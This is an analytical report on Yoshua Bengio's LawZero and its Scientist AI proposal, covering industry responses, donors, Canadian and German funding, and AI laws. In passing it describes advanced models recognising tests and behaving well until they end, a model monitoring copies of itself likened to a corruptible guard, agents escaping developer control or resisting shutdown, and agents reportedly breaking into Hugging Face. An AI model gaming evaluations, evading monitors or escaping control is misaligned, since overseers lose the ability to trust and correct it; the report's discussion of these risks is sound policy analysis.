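Catherine Saine, LawZero's vice-president of development and operations, told Patriquin in July 2026 that she envisioned working with companies, including Cohere, to build LawZero's method into their systems. Patriquin reported no deal. LawZero had not decided what it would eventually sell, but Saine mentioned a guardrail for existing models and perhaps a new model to rival ChatGPT and Claude.

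Bengio expects the first customers to come from fields such as banking and the military, where an unreliable agent can do a lot of damage and buyers might accept a less capable system if it is safer. The guardrail is also easier to adopt than a new kind of model, because companies can add it to the monitors they already use. The larger plan needs a rich partner. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero could not train an agent to compete with the best on its own, and that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions of dollars.

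### The November plans to slow down

In late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both put forward ways to pace AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

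The reported measures concern timing, security and the level of ability, and do not include a move to non-agentic systems. A guardrail like LawZero's could in principle count as a safeguard under OpenAI's plan if LawZero could show that it works.

One of Anthropic's measures resembles a request Bengio made in May, when he asked companies not to let an untrusted AI design its successor. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The wait gives staff some time to look for problems, but it does not address Bengio's main worry that advanced models can tell when someone is testing them and behave well until the test is over.

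OpenAI's suggested measure of ability could be bad for Scientist AI. Pachocki proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A system built to predict well might reach the limit early even if it took no actions, while a company could use reinforcement learning to make an agent more capable without improving its text prediction. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised the second problem in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argued that the measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the kind of training Bengio most wants them to avoid.

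### Why the companies have not taken it up

Most of what is publicly known about the companies' reasons comes from Bengio, who has an interest in how people see his project. Without accusing them of bad intentions, he says that they do not really understand the work and that competition keeps them focused on small changes. A company that held back a dangerous model would fall behind and lose its influence, so each company's choice makes sense for itself even if the result is bad for everyone.

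He also thinks people at the companies are biased about their own work. In January 2026 he told Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, that many leaders of the major AI companies share his concerns but believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good. He called this "motivated cognition", in which people shut out thoughts that threaten their self-image, and said he had done the same for years. In the 80,000 Hours interview he said companies also develop a kind of groupthink that makes their staff too optimistic. Wiblin was less sure, because the technical reports that companies publish with their models did not strike him as very confident.

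Joe Benton, who worked on Anthropic's safety team, supports the part about competition. He wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. The claim that companies misunderstand Scientist AI has no comparable support. Their silence since LawZero published its mathematics could also mean that they read it and were unconvinced, or that they are waiting for experiments.

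The companies' alternative is to keep improving and monitoring the models they have. Wiblin, who does not work for any of them, illustrated the reasoning with hypothetical numbers. If current practices carry a 50% risk of disaster and fixing their worst faults would lower it to 10%, the fixes would reduce the risk by 40 percentage points. A completely safe design could then remove only the remaining 10, so most safety researchers work on the fixes.

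Bengio replied that both approaches can be pursued, and that an alternative would cost a fraction of what companies now spend. Wiblin's figures also depend on the fixes working. If they work, a new design with a 20% chance of being ready in time lowers the risk by only 2 percentage points on average. If they fail and the risk stays at 50%, the same design lowers it by 10 points. The design's value therefore depends largely on how likely the fixes are to fail. Bengio expects them to fail as models get smarter, though he concedes that nobody can be certain.

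The same disagreement arises over monitoring. Wiblin understood from Anthropic's published documents that the company used its Mythos model to monitor Mythos because weaker models did the job less well. Bengio compared such a monitor to a prison guard who can be corrupted. Replacing the copy with an equally capable Scientist AI would require a second training run, so if a frontier model costs $1 billion to train, the company would spend about $2 billion in total. Bengio accepted that the cost would roughly double. Fine-tuning an existing model would be much cheaper but would not provide the mathematical guarantee.

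### Bengio's appeal to company staff

On 8 October 2026, the news site Transformer published Bengio's open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He addressed it to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that he had long played down the dangers himself so he could keep doing research he loved.

In the letter, Bengio acknowledged that people inside the companies have real reasons to stay, since they have far more information and resources than the public and can use them to bring about change. But he objected that their safety work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the argument that the United States must get ahead of China, and each company's claim that only it would use the technology morally. He wrote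 that Altman and Amodei had given speeches much like his own to the UN Security Council a week earlier, but were not acting like leaders who believe they have a choice.

Bengio also uses the letter to recruit for LawZero, which he said lacked time and "people like you". Engineers who have trained the largest models would bring experience that a small nonprofit needs. But he also wants the companies to adopt his method, and he is asking the staff most likely to argue for it internally to leave. The appeal makes most sense if he has largely given up on persuading the companies from within.

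Part of the letter fits poorly with his earlier talk of groupthink. It quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September, on the "atmosphere of almost resignation" there. Coxon said that colleagues who saw a decent chance of the race spiralling out of control had accepted it and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. These people already believe the danger is real, so to leave they would need a reason to think that leaving would reduce it. Some have concluded that they can say what they think and stay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

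No company or named employee appears to have publicly replied to the letter by early December, and no one is known to have resigned because of it. Coxon and Benton had both left Anthropic before Bengio wrote it, and Benton's next job was at METR.

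## Endorsements from researchers, governance advocates and philanthropic funders

No frontier company has adopted Scientist AI, but philanthropists have funded its early development, giving LawZero about US$35 million by spring 2026. By then, two former prime ministers had also joined LawZero's advisory council. Governance advocates have argued publicly for building AI tools instead of autonomous systems. Most of this support is for AI safety research in general or for LawZero's aims. Very little appears to come from outside experts who have examined the design and expect it to work.

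### The first donors

LawZero had nearly $30 million when it launched in June 2025, Booth (2025) reported in *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Has a Plan to Make AI More Trustworthy*. LawZero named five early donors without saying how much each had given:

- Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype
- Schmidt Sciences, the research philanthropy of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy
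- Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving
- the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI
- the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages charitable funds on behalf of other donors

These five decisions may not have been independent. LawZero's home page credits Tallinn with giving through two channels, including a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

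Open Philanthropy had supported Bengio long before he proposed Scientist AI. Its *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) records a four-year, $2.4 million grant to the institute now called Mila for technical research on potential risks from advanced AI. Of that, $1.6 million was for Bengio and his co-investigators. Open Philanthropy gave the same broad reason for another grant to Mila, of $2 million over two years. It does not appear to have published a separate explanation for its gift to LawZero.

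Schmidt Sciences has been more specific about what it is funding. Its project profile, *Yoshua Bengio*, describes a proposal for "quantitative safety guardrails", which matches the use that LawZero expects to deliver first. The grant came from a programme that gave a little over $10 million to 27 projects, an average of roughly $370,000 each. Schmidt Sciences said it wanted to encourage scientists to work on AI safety. The other recipients include Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, and Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI. Schmidt Sciences is funding researchers with such different views to build up the field, so its grants are little evidence of which of them it thinks is right.

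Tallinn does not seem to have publicly explained his gift to LawZero, but one of his other grant programmes shows how he approaches such decisions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a round in which 12 evaluators estimated how much good additional money would do at each applicant. Tallinn then decided how much to defer to each evaluator. The recommended grants totalled $34.33 million, mostly for groups working on AI. The largest listed was about $2 million for the AI Futures Project, or 6% of the total. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was recommended for $1.6 million. It is the successor to the Singularity Institute, whose co-founder Yudkowsky had criticised tool AI.

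LawZero is not on that list, so Tallinn funded it in another way. If he reasoned similarly, he thought extra money would do more good at LawZero than in many other places. That could be true even of a project that will probably fail, as long as success would be valuable enough.

The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems* notes that many of LawZero's first donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources and whose members often focus on dramatic, long-term risks from AI. Goldman likewise describes Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute as existential-risk funders, which try to prevent human extinction or similarly permanent disasters. These donors' gifts show that LawZero is credible to people who were already looking for such projects, but they are weaker evidence that Bengio has persuaded anyone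 new.

### The Gates Foundation and NVIDIA

The Gates Foundation, best known for its work on health and poverty, broadened this group of donors. *LawZero Receives Grant to Develop Safe-by-Design AI Systems* (LawZero, 2025) announced on 25 August 2025 a grant from the foundation for AI safety benchmarks and algorithms. It also mentions guardrails, scientific research and drug discovery as uses for Scientist AI.

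LawZero did not disclose the size of the grant. It said it had raised more than $35 million, up from $30 million at its launch, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025). The grant may not equal the difference, because both totals are rounded and other donors may have given money in between.

The announcement quotes only LawZero's two co-presidents, Bengio and Sam Ramadori, so the foundation's reasons are unclear. Hemmadi notes that the foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, had said it would use AI to help reduce poverty and improve health, and wanted low-income countries involved in designing the technology. Those aims fit Scientist AI's use as a research aid better than its use as a guardrail, but Suzman was speaking about AI in general.

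Philanthropic giving seems to have slowed after that. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026) still put the total at about $35 million in May 2026. LawZero hoped to reach hundreds of millions with government help, and Canada and Germany have since made a large commitment.

The chipmaker NVIDIA is the only company known to have contributed. LawZero (2026) announced in July 2026, in *LawZero advances safe-by-design AI with support from NVIDIA*, a donation of computing resources for training and testing parts of Scientist AI. The announcement did not give the donation's value or NVIDIA's reason for making it. NVIDIA also sells chips to developers of AI agents, so helping LawZero does not commit it to either side of the argument. The donation is still useful to LawZero because computing power is one of the main things it lacks.

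### The board and the advisory council

In January 2026 LawZero (2026), in *LawZero Appoints 7 Global Leaders*, announced a board of directors and the first member of a separate Global Advisory Council. Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, chairs the board. The other directors are:

- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and once sat on California's highest court
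- Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*
- Valérie Pisano, chief executive of Mila
- John Rose, a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce
- Bengio himself

Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, was the first to join the council.

The two bodies oversee LawZero's strategy, and their priorities for the first year included raising money and finding computing power. Bengio told Goldman that he also wanted help with decisions that are "not just technical", such as whom to work with, how to share the research and how to keep it from becoming "a tool of domination". A judge or a former prime minister may have more to offer on these questions than a computer scientist. Apart from Bengio, none of the appointees is known for technical AI research, and the announcement quotes none of the others.

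When Jacinda Ardern, a former prime minister of New Zealand, joined the council in March, she rejected what she called a "false debate" between technological progress and safety (LawZero, *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand*, 2026). She said LawZero's approach could let governments, businesses and society enjoy the benefits of AI while avoiding its risks. Bengio had similarly told Booth that it was a false choice to think people need agents to get the rewards of AI.

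Council members receive no pay, so Ardern and Löfven have no obvious financial motive. They have put their reputations behind the project, which suggests that they trust Bengio and share his aims. Ardern did not say in her statement whether she saw Scientist AI mainly as a guardrail, a research aid or a replacement for agents.

### Support among AI researchers

Technical endorsements are much harder to find. Bengio told Goldman that his optimism about a technical solution is uncommon among researchers and organisations that focus on catastrophic risks from AI. On LessWrong, Raymond D offered only qualified praise.

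LawZero's *Team* page lists the head of METR, the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and the chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave. Their presence suggests that they consider the work worth some of their time. But researchers often advise projects whose conclusions they doubt, and LawZero does not say what they think of the design.

Bengio's reputation probably explains part of his support. LawZero's announcements routinely introduce him as the most-cited AI researcher in the world. He also advises other funders. Schmidt Sciences lists him and Kolter on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI under control. His record is good reason to think he can recruit able colleagues and recognise a promising idea, but it doesn't prove whether Scientist AI works, especially since LeCun, who shared the Turing Award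 with him, rejects its premise.

### The case for tools instead of autonomous systems

Some advocates of strict AI rules want roughly what Bengio first proposed, though they arrived at that position differently. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, spoke at the Web Summit in Lisbon in November 2024, three months before Bengio's group published its full design. Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI* (2024) reports that he urged people to build "tool AI" and called artificial general intelligence (AGI) "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable". By AGI he meant AI that is smarter than people and can do virtually any task.

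Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, developed the argument in a long essay. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023; last revised March 2025) proposes that governments prevent the development of AGI and superintelligence. The chapter *Engineering the future* sorts AI systems by whether they are autonomous, general and highly capable. Aguirre would forbid systems that fully combine all three properties and allow those with one or two, though he warns that systems with two need careful management. He would allow, for example, smart, general "oracles" that only answer questions.

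Aguirre thinks humanity "may lose surprisingly little" by holding off on AGI. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is extremely good at its task and took about 1/100,000 of the computation used for GPT-4. Physicists and doctors could use such tools to work faster without being replaced. He concedes that cures for some diseases would take longer and calls this a real loss. But if some great benefit turns out to require AGI, people can still build it once they know how to do so safely, whereas they may not be able to undo a disaster.

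With a useful alternative, society gives up less by imposing strict rules on agents. Suppose it would gain 100 units of benefit from unrestricted agents and 60 from the narrow tools that already exist. Banning agents would then lose 40 units. If Scientist AI raised the benefit available without agents to 85, the ban would lose only 15. Suppose also that agents might cause a catastrophe, with a loss of 1,000 units, which the ban would prevent. Scientist AI would lower the chance of catastrophe above which the ban is worthwhile from 4% to 1.5%, so people who consider the danger fairly small could also support the ban.

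Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, accepts the main premise. In an endorsement of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, published on the essay's website, he writes that "we can get those enormous benefits without creating artificial general intelligence". Neither he nor Aguirre mentions Scientist AI there.

The premise is easier to accept for science than for ordinary work. Companies such as OpenAI and Google want to build virtual employees that can do almost any job, and a system that only answers questions would not replace an employee. That would be a large loss for the companies, but Aguirre sees some advantage in it because fewer people would lose their jobs at once. How much would be lost under a ban therefore depends partly on whether one counts replacing workers as a benefit.

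A rule against agents would also be difficult to enforce. Aguirre acknowledges that a very general and capable system may be easy to turn into an autonomous one, the same objection critics made to Scientist AI. The rule would therefore have to cover the software that people build around a predictor. His later essay series, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, adds legal liability, limits on access and external guardrails. Scientist AI could in principle serve as one of those guardrails.

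LawZero's plans now fit this argument less well. The predictor alone would be general and capable but not autonomous, so Aguirre could allow it. The agent LawZero wants to build from it might be general, capable and autonomous. Aguirre would accept such a system only with a guarantee, which he defines as a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. LawZero's theorem does not yet give that probability, and it does not cover the agent. Someone who supports tool AI could therefore welcome the predictor but oppose the agent.

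### The case for trying several approaches

Bengio also makes an argument for funding that donors can accept even if they expect Scientist AI to fail. "The stakes are so high, we should try multiple approaches," he told 80,000 Hours. He thought it foolish to put all the money into correcting and monitoring current systems when nobody knows whether that will be enough.

The argument is strongest if the two approaches would fail for different reasons. Suppose current methods have a 40% chance of making advanced AI safe and Scientist AI has a 10% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 46%. If Scientist AI would work only when current methods also work, the chance stays at 40%. The real case is probably in between, because Scientist AI would avoid some risks that come from imitation and reinforcement learning but, like current methods, relies on neural networks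 behaving as intended in situations they did not encounter in training.

Bengio also said that even a 1% chance of everyone dying was unacceptable to him. That is a reason to look hard for solutions, but it applies equally to every proposal that might reduce the risk. A donor still has to decide whether LawZero would use the next million dollars better than, for example, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities. Bengio answers that he sees no better path at the moment and has strong theoretical grounds for this one, but accepting that answer still requires the donor to trust the design.

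Funding LawZero has cost little so far. Booth compared its first $30 million with the roughly $200 billion that large technology companies had spent on AI the year before, or about $6,700 for every dollar LawZero had raised. A modest chance of success can justify a grant of that size, but the billions of dollars that a full-sized model would cost are harder to justify.

Funders can limit their risk by paying in stages, and the early donors have in effect paid for the first stage, a set of small experiments. Suppose the experiments cost $35 million and have a 10% chance of producing results good enough to justify a $3 billion training run. Funding the large model only if they succeed would cost $335 million on average, including the experiments. Committing to the large model at the outset would cost $3 billion even if the idea proved unsound.

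## Government funding and mentions in official reports

On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to LawZero. At C$1.40 to the US dollar, that is about US$214 million, or six times the US$35 million that LawZero had raised from private donors by the spring. But no government appears to have passed a law that favours Scientist AI, or non-agentic AI in general, over the agents that companies are building.

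### From a letter of intent to C$300 million

In July 2025, when LawZero was new, the Government of Canada (2025) announced that it was joining and helping to fund a British alignment research project. The project offered researchers grants of up to $1.8 million, computing time and introductions to private investors. Bengio sat on its advisory board, but the money was for many kinds of alignment research.

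LawZero's funding came from a trade and technology partnership. Canada and Germany formed a Digital Alliance in December 2025. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025) lists "growing commercial champions" and getting more businesses to use AI among its aims. On 14 February 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, and Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, signed a declaration on AI in Munich. They named LawZero's work as a potential area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), but announced no money for it.

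Five days later, at an event in New Delhi, Solomon said Canada had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. A letter of intent usually records a plan without obliging anyone to pay. Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*, reported that LawZero wanted to grow to more than 200 staff but could not yet say how much money it was asking for. The Gentle Light's news summary, *Ottawa plans major investment in LawZero to support AI safety*, cites an unnamed source who put the amount under discussion at more than $100 million. That figure is second-hand, and the talks continued for months afterwards.

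Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a national AI strategy on 4 June. At the launch, Solomon praised LawZero alongside Cohere, which already sells AI models. Patriquin reported that LawZero's co-president, Sam Ramadori, was still seeking federal money for staff and computing in mid-July.

The commitment came in September at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montreal where Germany was the guest country. LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of "up to" C$300 million, though some headlines said it had received that amount. An AFP report, published by BNN Bloomberg as *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026), describes the money as "split jointly" between the two governments, which does not necessarily mean equally. Neither government appears to have published its share, its conditions or a payment schedule.

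The full amount would give LawZero C$100 million a year if spread over three years, but only C$30 million a year over ten. LawZero had about 40 staff in July, and Ramadori expected about 100 within a year and well over 300 eventually. If each employee cost C$200,000 a year, 300 would cost C$60 million a year, twice what a ten-year schedule would provide, without counting computing.

### Computing in Canada and an office in Berlin

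LawZero plans to spend the money on a larger international research team and on computing. Riehl (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that it will set up dedicated machines in Canada with two Canadian data centre companies, Hypertec and 5C, and open an office in Berlin. Fortin (2026) adds in *ALL IN 2026* that only part of the computing infrastructure will be in Canada. The partners do not appear to have said how large the infrastructure will be. Each government would be funding something in its own country, although neither has publicly called the office or the data centre a condition of funding.

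LawZero calls the Canadian machines "sovereign", a term that describes who controls them and where they are located. However, the Government of Canada acknowledges in *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that other countries make almost all the specialised chips used for AI. A foreign government could therefore restrict the supply of new chips even if it had no power over the data centre.

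The cost of a training run gives a rough idea of what the money could buy. LawZero's first planned experiments use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Training an ordinary 10-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 1.2 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, or six per parameter per token. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for C$4 an hour, the run costs about C$330,000. Scientist AI would need more computing because it also has to generate and check explanations, but even a run that cost 20 times as much would come to less than C$7 million.

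At the same prices, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about C$280 million, nearly the whole commitment. The public money could therefore pay for many small experiments and some larger ones, but not for the full-scale model, which Bengio expects to cost billions of dollars.

LawZero's founders chose a nonprofit structure partly to protect the organisation from government pressure. But if the two governments pay the full amount, they will have supplied about 86% of the money LawZero is known to have raised, using the same exchange rate. A funder that large can influence research without giving orders, because the staff know who decides on the next grant. For example, if LawZero found that its predictor was safe but that the agent it hopes to build from the predictor was not, a government that had paid for a product able to compete abroad might be disappointed. LawZero would need enough independence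 to publish the result anyway. The grant terms, if published, would show how well protected it is.

### Safety, industry and national independence

The ministers have given three kinds of reason for their support, often in the same speech. The first is safety. In New Delhi, Solomon said that safety research "cannot be an afterthought" and must keep up with what AI can do. In June he described LawZero's system as a way to oversee the agents that frontier companies are deploying around the world. This appears to be the most specific reason either minister has given. It concerns the use of Scientist AI as a guardrail on agents, and he did not argue that it should replace them.

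The second reason is economic. In Munich, Solomon called AI "foundational to economic strength and national security", and Wildberger spoke of long-term economic strength and new opportunities for companies. Neither reason depends on Scientist AI being non-agentic, so a government could give both for supporting almost any promising AI laboratory.

The third is independence from foreign suppliers. Both ministers said in February that they wanted to strengthen their countries' technological sovereignty, meaning their ability to use and govern technology without depending on others. When the funding came in September, Solomon said it would strengthen "Canada's sovereign AI capacity" and help to build AI "on Canadian terms". LawZero being Canadian was clearly part of its appeal, though he also said the next generation of AI should be safe and responsible.

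These reasons can support each other. Canada depends heavily on foreign AI systems, and a Canadian guardrail could give it some control over them even if it never builds a rival to the best models. If a Halifax hospital used an American agent to manage its computers, a separate Canadian system could block a dangerous action without waiting for the American company to fix its model. The argument fails if the guardrail is much less capable than the agent, or if the foreign company won't let outside software inspect its agent's actions.

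In the strategy, the government argues that making AI safer should help it spread, and so support economic growth, because people will not use technology they think is dangerous. In the year to mid-2025, 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to make products or provide services, and the government wants 60% to use it by 2034. It cites a survey in which Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI, and reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity.

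On this reasoning, LawZero could be worth funding even to someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely. But the same reasoning supports anything that makes customers more confident, including products that don't make a catastrophe less likely. Much of the strategy's discussion of protection covers children's safety online, personal data, deepfakes, and automated decisions about jobs and loans. These differ from Bengio's main worry, because an AI system could do very well on all of them and still resist being switched off.

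Canada's strategy also aims to give every post-secondary student access to "trusted AI agents". Using Scientist AI as a guardrail suits that plan because it could help make the agents trustworthy, but the plan fits poorly with Bengio's original case for building non-agentic systems instead of agents.

The ministers had named LawZero as a possible partner five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so public alarm does not explain how the funding began. By September several researchers had also resigned from AI companies with warnings about human extinction. These events may have made the announcement easier to defend.

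Criticism of the grant is hard to find in either country. The Canadian business leaders who complained about "doom and gloom" were objecting to Bengio's warnings, and they spoke before the governments made their commitment. Critics could still reasonably question the grant's size and timing. Its ceiling is higher than the C$200 million that the strategy sets aside to start a programme of AI projects for public benefit, beginning with health, although Germany will pay part of the LawZero grant. LawZero also has not yet published results showing that its method works on a trained model. A defender could answer that the experiments need funding, so a government that waits for results may never get them. Paying in stages would address much of the concern, but there is no public schedule, so outsiders cannot tell whether the governments plan to do this.

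### International reports and Bengio's two roles

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on advanced AI and its risks. Governments asked for it at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, with advice from an expert panel nominated by some 30 countries and several international organisations. The second edition followed in February 2026.

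Neither edition recommends Scientist AI, because the reports describe what researchers know and where they disagree, and do not make policy recommendations. The first edition also came out a month before Bengio and his colleagues published the full design. That edition discusses the possibility of AI systems operating outside anyone's control, and notes that experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Someone who takes that danger seriously could still prefer better monitoring, stricter limits on access or a pause in development to a new kind of AI.

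The second edition came out less than three weeks before Solomon announced the letter of intent, which makes Bengio's position more delicate. He was leading an assessment that governments use to understand AI risks while his nonprofit, LawZero, was seeking government money to reduce them. He also sits on the Canadian government's AI advisory council. None of this shows that he used one position to help the other. His views on the risks were public long before LawZero existed, and he had to work with so many other experts that he could not easily have used the report to promote it.

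A favourable passage about Scientist AI in a report that Bengio chairs would be weak evidence of independent support. Chairs usually handle such a conflict of interest by disclosing it and letting others write and review any passage about their own work. The conflict would be more serious if the report began to recommend particular research programmes, since LawZero could then gain directly from the recommendations.

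The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which grew out of a conference in Singapore in April 2025, recommends research questions that deserve attention. It groups them into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. LawZero's work belongs to the last two groups, because the predictor is an attempt to build a trustworthy system and the guardrail is a way to control other systems. Bengio, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, who all think people can get much of the benefit of AI without building highly autonomous systems, helped write the document. Its list is evidence of what a large group of researchers could agree to study, but it does not commit governments to fund any item or companies to adopt one.

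The United Nations has taken no position on the Scientist AI design. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments on AI governance. It asked the panel for reports that inform policy without prescribing it. The resolution does not rank agents and predictors. The United Nations University, a research and teaching body, published an article on Bengio's proposal, but the article is commentary and does not represent the policy of UN member states.

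### What the laws regulate

No law or bill in the United States, the European Union, Canada or China appears to favor non-agentic systems. Lawmakers have mostly based their rules on how much computing power a developer used, what people use the system for, or what harm it could cause, so a developer who switched from agents to a predictor would often face the same duties.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to treating autonomy as a risk. Its definition of an AI system covers software with "varying levels of autonomy", including software that only outputs predictions, so it would cover Scientist AI. The Act also has stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". By default, these include any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also add a model below that threshold, based on factors such as how autonomous it is and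 which tools it can use.

At the prices assumed earlier, 10^25 operations would cost about C$28 million, so LawZero could afford to cross the threshold. The Act would then allow it to argue that its model's particular characteristics keep it from posing a systemic risk. LawZero could plausibly cite the model's lack of goals, but that might not be enough, because people could still misuse the model.

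California's SB 53, adopted in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control, a danger that comes mainly from agents. It also includes a model giving expert help with making a biological or chemical weapon, which an oracle that answers every question honestly could do. The law lets developers choose how to reduce these risks, so a company could cite a guardrail like LawZero's in its safety plan but does not have to use one.

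The US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill in September 2025 that would make developers submit their most advanced models to a government testing programme. The programme would assess models by their abilities and risks, without setting easier requirements for non-agentic ones.

China's 2023 rules for generative AI focus on services offered to the public and set requirements for their content, training data and handling of personal information. The rules clearly cover a system that only answers questions. Canada has no general AI law. Its last attempt, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have regulated "high-impact" systems according to their use, but it lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. In its 2026 strategy, the government promises new laws on privacy and online safety.

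Lawmakers could mildly favor non-agentic AI by reducing the reporting duties for models that have no memory, no tools and no training on the results of their actions. They would then have to decide which duties apply when a customer adds ordinary software that turns such a model into an agent. Keeping the lighter duties would make the rule easy to evade, while giving the customer the full duties would make many small businesses responsible for risks they could not assess.

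Canada could also support Scientist AI by buying it. In the strategy, the government plans to become an "anchor customer" for Canadian AI companies, placing early orders to help them grow. It could extend this to LawZero and require a guardrail on the agents that its own departments use. This would be a much bigger commitment than a research grant, because the guardrail's mistakes would harm the departments that relied on it. Before signing a contract, officials would need to know how often the guardrail misses harmful actions and how often it blocks harmless ones. LawZero has not yet published either figure for a working system.
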